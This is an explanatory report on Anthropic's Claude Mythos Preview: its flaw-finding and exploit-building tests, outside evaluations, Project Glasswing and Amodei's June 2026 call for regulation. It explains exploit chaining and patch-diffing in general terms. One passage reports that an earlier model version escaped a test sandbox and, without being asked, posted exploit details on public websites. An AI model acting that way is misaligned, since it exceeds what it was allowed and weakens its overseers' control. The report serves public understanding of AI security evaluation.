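# Claude Mythos Preview as evidence for AI regulation in Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay

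## The essay, the models and the order of events

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for binding regulation of the most capable AI models. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. He called it perhaps the "most emblematic example" of AI's power and risks.

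Amodei made two claims about Mythos Preview. The first is that the most advanced models now pose real computer security risks and could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. The second, a political claim, is that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now have strategic importance for whole countries, which would settle a years-long argument. Tests can check the security claim, at least in part. The political claim is a judgement that relies heavily on what this one model can do, because Amodei thought the other dangers he named, biological weapons and AI systems acting outside human control, might follow soon.

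Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Individuals and companies can pay for a subscription. Software developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word, for the text they send and receive, either directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes the three sizes available in the spring of 2026: Haiku, the smallest and cheapest; Sonnet, in the middle; and Opus, the largest. Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus, which Anthropic calls Mythos-class. Amodei therefore had a commercial stake in the model he cited as evidence of danger.

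### Three models with similar names

Three Mythos-class models come into the story, and their names invite confusion.

The model in the essay is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that day, stated that Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available, and the company never did.

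Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day before the essay. They are two configurations of one underlying model, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "a new large language model" in the technical document accompanying the release. Fable 5 is publicly available, and its filters redirect risky requests, such as those about hacking, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of those filters removed, and Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners. Anthropic presented Mythos 5 as an upgrade for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and told them to expect it to be comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

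| Model | Date | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations only | $25 / $125, after free credits |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public, with filters on risky topics | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview, with other vetted users to follow | $10 / $50 |

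The essay discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one Anthropic released the day before. Some accounts conflate the two. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says Anthropic first judged "this model" too disruptive for all but a handful of organisations, then released a public version of it less than three months later. The technology site 9to5Google headlined its story *Claude Mythos goes public in new Fable 5 model*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, distinguishes the models in the text, but the caption above it reads as though Anthropic were now releasing the model it had once thought too dangerous. Other accounts are more careful. *Behold Mythos!*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, for example, describes the two June models as updates to Mythos Preview, which had stayed under strict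 limits since April.

Anthropic's naming causes some of the confusion, because "Mythos" is both the name of a tier and part of two models' names. The essay is also somewhat imprecise. Amodei gives Mythos Preview as his example, but three sentences later he writes of the risks that "Mythos-class models" present, a phrase that also covers the models Anthropic had just put on sale.

Confusing Fable 5 with Mythos Preview makes little difference to a judgment of raw ability, because the two models are close, but it does distort the argument. A reader who confuses them will conclude that Amodei sold a model to the public on Tuesday and cited the same model as a national danger on Wednesday. The model he sold on Tuesday was newer, with similar underlying ability, and sat behind a set of filters. How much that difference matters depends on how well the filters work.

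Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei saying in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. But Fable 5 was released in June, only two months after Mythos Preview was announced, so the four months must have started before the announcement or ended after the June release.

### The order of events

All dates are in 2026.

- 26 March: the magazine *Fortune* reports that Anthropic has left drafts about an unreleased model in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirms that it is testing the model.
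- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners.
- 10 June: Amodei publishes "Policy on the AI Exponential".
- 12 June: the US government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switches both models off for everyone.
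- 30 June: the government lifts its controls. Fable 5 returns the next day.

The March leak was an accident. Anthropic's blog publishing system made uploaded files public by default, leaving close to 3,000 unpublished items where anyone could search them. Two outside security researchers found the material, which included a draft announcement for a model named Claude Mythos. Nolan reported that the draft described the model as far ahead of any other in its cyber capabilities and warned of a coming wave of models able to exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. The draft already contained the plan to start with defenders. The public therefore first learned of Mythos from a warning Anthropic had not yet published, almost two weeks before the official announcement.

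The June suspension did not affect Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as affected and says customers kept access to all its other models. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

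Amodei therefore had nine weeks of public evidence about Mythos Preview to draw on when he wrote the essay, but only one day of public use of Fable 5. Anthropic has since replaced the June models. By November it was selling Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and offering Mythos 5.2 to security teams that applied for it.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. One of several definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to produce an adverse effect. An exploit is working code, or a specially built input, that uses the vulnerability to make the software do something it should not allow, such as giving a stranger control of the machine. A patch is corrected code that the software's maintainers release to fix the flaw.

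A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers have not yet discovered, so no patch exists and even fully updated machines are exposed. An N-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers have disclosed and patched, but that remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The delay between a patch's release and its installation is called the "patch gap".

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. The attacker compares the program before and after the update and works backwards from the changes to the mistake they corrected. This used to take specialists weeks, which protected people who were slow to update. Even then, the protection often ran out before people updated. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days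 after Microsoft had published the fix, and it still hit plenty of unpatched machines. A tool that speeds up this work therefore does harm without discovering any new vulnerabilities, because it leaves defenders less time to update.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A search for flaws usually ends with a proof of concept, often an input that crashes the program. The crash proves that the flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it, but it doesn't give the attacker control, and often nobody gets any further. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the attacker still has to turn the flaw into a small, dependable power, such as reading or overwriting a piece of memory, and then combine several such powers into a complete attack.

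Modern systems are designed to make flaws hard to combine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Its core, the kernel, places its code and data at random positions in memory. An attacker who finds a flaw that lets them overwrite any position they choose still cannot tell what they are overwriting, so the flaw is close to useless by itself. They need a second flaw that lets them read memory and learn where things are. With both flaws, an ordinary user can find the record of their own privileges and change it to take control of the whole machine. Some attacks need three or four flaws used in sequence, and fail if any step fails.

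Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model before Mythos Preview, was much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic sent 112 of its findings to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all were genuine bugs. But when Carlini and colleagues had it try to build exploits from flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

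A model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them favours defenders, because they can fix a flaw once they find it, while attackers must also build an exploit. Mythos Preview could both find flaws and build exploits, and Cheng and colleagues give its skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it to everyone.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's alternative to a general release of Mythos Preview. It was meant to give the people who maintain important software a head start in using the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had one as good. Anthropic did not expect this head start to last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without protections against misuse.

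The programme opened with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most of them make operating systems, browsers, chips, network equipment or security products, so a repair by one of them can protect a very large number of users. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could search their own code for flaws, as well as open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which often has only a few volunteers maintaining it.

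Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits were for Anthropic's own model, so the company's expense was computing time, which probably cost a good deal less than the credits' face value. Participants who used up their credits would pay the prices in the table above. The partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

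On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. The day before, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join.

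Another reason Anthropic limited access was that it did not trust its own filters. To offer such a model to everyone, it needed safeguards that would stop attackers without blocking defenders, who ask much the same questions. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards. One week later, it released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

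## What Anthropic reported about the model, April to June 2026

Anthropic published its evidence about Claude Mythos Preview on three dates. On 7 April, the day it announced the model, it published a system card, which reports a developer's tests of a new model, and a long technical post by Carlini and colleagues. On 22 May it published a post on exploit development and a progress report on Project Glasswing. On 8 June, two days before Amodei's essay, it published a post on N-days.

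Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, on a model that few outsiders could use. Independent work supports the general finding. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models, and the research group Epoch AI judged the model a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's own reports matter mainly as evidence of how large the advance was and how many real flaws the model found.

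### How the search worked

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or to other systems. They gave Mythos Preview a short instruction that amounted to "find a security vulnerability in this program" and left it to work. In a typical run, the model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check for them. The run ended with either no finding or a bug report and a proof of concept.

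Anthropic ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file, so that they would not all find the same bug. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, with high scores for files that handle data from the internet and low scores for files that only define constants. Anthropic started with the highest-rated files. Another copy of the model then read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important, which filtered out bugs that would affect almost nobody. Professional security contractors checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers.

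The team concentrated on memory-safety flaws, mistakes that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. These are easy to confirm because a standard tool detects the faulty access as it happens, which also exposes invented flaws. There is no equivalent check for logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate them as reliably.

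They also preferred undiscovered flaws, which a model cannot have memorised, to the usual test sets of old ones. A model may have read about an old flaw during training, and when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

The post also describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete exploit by morning. This anecdote comes without a success rate, but it is relevant to whether people without security training could use such a model for attacks.

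### Comparisons with Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same crashes, Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes 250 runs, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. In each run the model had to pick a promising crash and build an exploit that could read and copy a secret file, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The target was the engine of Firefox 147, an old version, in a test harness without the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a compromised web page and the rest of the computer. None of the 181 exploits would by itself have taken over a web user's computer.

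Nearly all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, which the model repeatedly singled out from different starting points. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs and published the results as charts. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, full control fell from 72.4% of runs (181) to 4.4% (11). The share of runs with at least partial control stayed at about 85%.

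The comparison is fair because Opus had the same two bugs and mostly failed to exploit them. But the 181 successes mostly measure how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit two good bugs. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview reached full control through four different bugs, while Opus reached it unreliably through one.

A broader test used about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for bugs in open-source software by feeding it random input. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a project takes in data. Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it reached level 5 on ten fully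 patched targets.

Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker can try many targets and needs only a few attacks to succeed. Mythos Preview caused about twice as many crashes as Opus, but the larger change was in what it could do after a crash, which matches the Firefox result.

Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help. If they are right, other developers who make the same improvements will also produce models that are good at hacking, even if they don't intend to.

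### The OpenBSD flaw

The best-known finding is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls and routers and famous for its security. The flaw let an attacker repeatedly crash an OpenBSD machine over the network, but not take control of it.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to confirm that data sent over a network has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiving computer report which stretches of data it has, so that the sender resends only what is missing. The code checked where a reported stretch ended but not where it began, which was normally harmless. A second mistake nearby could cause a crash only if one number were too low and too high at the same time. A reviewer who noticed either mistake had good reason to dismiss it. But TCP's counters wrap around like a car's odometer, and without a check on where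 a stretch began, the code accepted values so extreme that they looked low in one comparison and high in another.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find such a combination. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, doubts that the crash ever happened in practice and points out that random testing would have had to hit one of those extreme values. OpenBSD's patch notice (2026) is dated 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The fix took three lines of code, and OpenBSD classed it as a reliability fix.

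Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer figure. That is still a small sum for a government, a criminal group or a large software company, though it is a lot for the volunteers who maintain much open-source code.

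In OpenBSD, the model found a flaw that experts had missed for decades, but its work on FreeBSD, a related operating system, is better evidence that it can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in a FreeBSD file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the server. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. Another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. FreeBSD was a fairly easy target, however, because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that piece of code.

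### Where the model failed

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans, the kernel's strong defences had stopped it from exploiting any of them. It was more successful at attacks from inside the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four Linux flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

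Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on shared hardware. A customer could easily have used the flaw to crash the host machine, but the model could not build an exploit that did more than that. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

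Anthropic distinguishes between defences that put a hard barrier in an attacker's way and defences that only make an attack tedious. It expects the second kind to lose much of its value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at scale.

The system card also reports tests of whole attacks, which outside partners ran on an early version of the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the partners' private cyber ranges end to end. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 10 hours or more. These networks had outdated software, reused passwords and no active defenders, and Anthropic concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. The model failed on another range, which simulated industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured,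 up-to-date sandbox.

An earlier version had escaped from a different sandbox during a behavioural test, in which a simulated user told it to break out and message the researcher in charge. It built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model, so the model had not escaped from Anthropic.

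Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview, a fact that bears directly on the case for regulation. According to a footnote in the card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model.

### "Thousands" of serious flaws

Anthropic claimed on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two levels of a four-level scale. Nobody had confirmed that many by then. The count relied on the model's own severity ratings, supported by a sample of 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up equally well, they had more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity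 ones, though they acknowledged that they could not be certain.

The reasoning works only if the 198 reports resemble the rest. They may not, because Anthropic's process sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first. The 98% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the scale has only four levels and a "medium" flaw rated "high" still counts as within one level.

By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

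| Result of the check | Number | Share of the 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw of any severity | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaw, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

The model was good at telling whether a flaw existed but worse at judging its severity. Nearly 500 of the flaws were real but less severe than it had estimated. The 62.4% is not directly comparable with April's 89%, because the April sample may have included flaws that the model rated medium or low. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the April sample made the model look better than it was.

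Anthropic projects nearly 3,900 serious flaws if the 62.4% holds for all 6,202. That is well below the model's own count, but "thousands" is still a reasonable estimate for open-source software. People had confirmed 1,094.

Anthropic had reported far fewer to the people who could fix them. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the company had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, meaning it had privately reported them to maintainers, who had patched 97. It sent 1,129 of the reports without a human check first, at the maintainers' request. Some other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched out of 5,087 reported.

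Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its list at the May pace. Garrity also objected that Anthropic published severity ratings without the scores behind them, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell why the model rated flaws too highly. In several cases the patch appeared to be older than Anthropic's report, which suggests that somebody else had found the flaw first.

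### Published hashes

In April, outsiders could check almost none of these findings. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published hashes of them instead.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. The same document always produces the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document, and in practice nobody can produce a second document with the same hash. Anthropic could therefore publish the hash of a secret bug report in April and release the report once a patch was out. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the report existed in April and had not changed since.

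A hash proves very little until the document behind it is released. Carlini and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell whether the hidden files are empty. Their post contained fifteen hashes, against a claim of thousands of flaws. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer, so a flaw they reported on 7 April could stay secret until 20 August, ten weeks after the essay.

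In May Anthropic extended the scheme to a public ledger of findings that it had reported or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each hash covers, including the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. The company therefore cannot change a rating later without leaving a trace. But Garrity found that the ledger still showed details of only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch, at about the time of the essay, so readers of the essay had to take the other findings on trust. Another ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication.

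### Benchmarks for building exploits

Standard tests were of little use by April. Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, still showed some difference between the models, but it only requires the model to crash the program. In May, Cheng and colleagues therefore used two new academic benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, that require a working exploit.

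| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 35 hacking puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |

The gap between the models widens as the test requires them to complete more of the attack, which supports Anthropic's view that the main advance was in exploitation.

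ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, covers flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. Each model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. An automatic grader then tests for 16 abilities that an attacker may gain along the way, up to taking over the whole V8 process, which in a browser means controlling a tab. V8's sandbox stays on. Besides Mythos Preview, only one model on the leaderboard took over V8, and it did so for two flaws with the help of proprietary software built around it. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with another exploit writer and dismissed as too complex. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

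ExploitGym covers far more software, but its standard version switches security protections off and allows two hours per flaw. Even so, Mythos Preview succeeded on only about 17% of the tasks. Its number of successes rises to 226 if runs that reached the goal through a flaw other than the assigned one are included. Mythos Preview was one of two models that could often exploit the kernel, the hardest part of the test.

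Cheng and colleagues ran a third test, Anthropic's SCONE-bench, on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, too recently for the models to have learned about them in training. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it stole $35 million in simulation, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. The number of successful exploits is probably a better measure than the dollar totals, which depend heavily on how much money each contract held.

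Anthropic has continued to use several of these tests. Its system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, which equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's cyber evaluations, includes results on Firefox 147, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### From patch to exploit

The 8 June post concerns N-days, flaws that are already publicly known. In April, Carlini and colleagues had given Mythos Preview a list of 100 such flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those 40 produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. But the flaws were old enough that the model could have read about them. For the June post, Xiao and colleagues used newer flaws and timed the work.

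For Firefox, the researchers took 18 recent patches to the JavaScript engine. The model received the public code change and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access and no confidential bug report. A crash counted only if it occurred in the unpatched copy and not in the patched one. Mythos Preview produced valid crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8, a newer public model than Opus 4.6, did so for 11. In the next stage, Mythos Preview produced full exploits for eight flaws and Opus 4.8 for two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. As in April, the target was only the engine, not the complete browser.

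Those times matter because Mozilla develops Firefox in public. For these flaws, the fix typically appeared in the public code 19 days before users received it in a new release. During that time, every Firefox user would have been exposed to an attacker who watched the code.

Windows is harder, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They gave the models the program files from before and after each patch, a comparison of the two versions, automatically reconstructed source code and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows, at a total cost of about $2,200. It built complete exploits for eight, each of which gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about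 $2,000 each. No other model completed one, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

The 31-minute figure from the Windows test is the time Mythos Preview took to produce its first crash, not its first working exploit. The test conditions helped keep this time short. The researchers tried each flaw three times and reported the fastest success, and they had configured the machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. They had also prepared the reconstructed code beforehand, which took about two hours for all the files.

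Even with a few more hours added, the model would work faster than most users install updates. Under Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices, and a device does not have to restart until day 11. The test also raised doubts about Microsoft's guidance on which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and a complete exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

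The results Xiao and colleagues report do not quite support their conclusion that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview built no complete exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws or for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and specialists at Anthropic had designed the set-up in which it worked. But an attacker may need only one exploit, and at $2,000 each, many people could afford to try. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an outsider would first need another way in. Xiao and colleagues did not test that step, nor did they test choosing targets or avoiding detection.

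## What outside testers and users found, April to June 2026

Anthropic's tests mostly measured what Claude Mythos Preview could do with a flaw in a single program. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, also tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a network.

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. Each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines.

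To test longer attacks, AISI built two cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects the model would have got further with more.

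The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range.

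In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Complete attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

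With only ten attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a range that every other model had failed to complete.

AISI describes its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" on which the attacker already has a foothold. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

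*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites a March note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The note appeared a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it describes earlier models. If Mythos Preview is just as noisy, its results on a network without alarms overstate what it could do on a monitored one.

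AISI is now building ranges with monitoring and real-time response. A report from the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that useful tests will probably need active defenders. It notes that such tests cost much more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

### How long a task the model can complete

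AISI also tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI uses 80% reliability, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes on its set of cyber tasks.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above the faster trend.

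AISI could not measure how far above, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what it allowed on the ranges. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the limit and the sixth every time without it.

The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI could not tell whether the two models, which different companies had produced within weeks of each other, were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

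### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal

Many sceptics drew on an early comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag puzzles. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but judging by these results, OpenAI had needed only a few weeks.

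The numbers were right, but they came from an older version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes the "early" version, an internal Anthropic checkpoint, from the much stronger "April" version that Anthropic gave to the organisations in Project Glasswing. The early version, which was the one in AISI's first report, was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI's May results came from the April version.

The choice of benchmarks also hid the gap, because many of the ones people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which of them is better. This can happen well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty and no model can solve them. In CyberGym, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions given to the models were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treated 95%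 as the highest possible score and suspected the true maximum was lower.

### Epoch AI's combined index

On 11 June, the day after Amodei's essay, Epoch AI published a review of all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score, using a modified version of its general index of AI capability. This method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

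The fifteen tests included AISI's puzzles and ranges, OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Only one was explicitly about defence, so the score mainly measures attack skills, above all exploit development.

Epoch AI adjusted some of the raw results. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, or 17%, but many of the 898 cannot give an attacker control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% can, so Epoch AI used 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the maximum. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate to about 27%.

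Epoch AI then plotted the scores against time. Models since early 2025 had followed a roughly straight line, and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have arrived in about November 2026, but Anthropic had one in April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The two intervals overlap, so the models could be close, going by the index alone. Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits, because the gaps were large on benchmarks that were not yet saturated. Anthropic's own models show a similar gap on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

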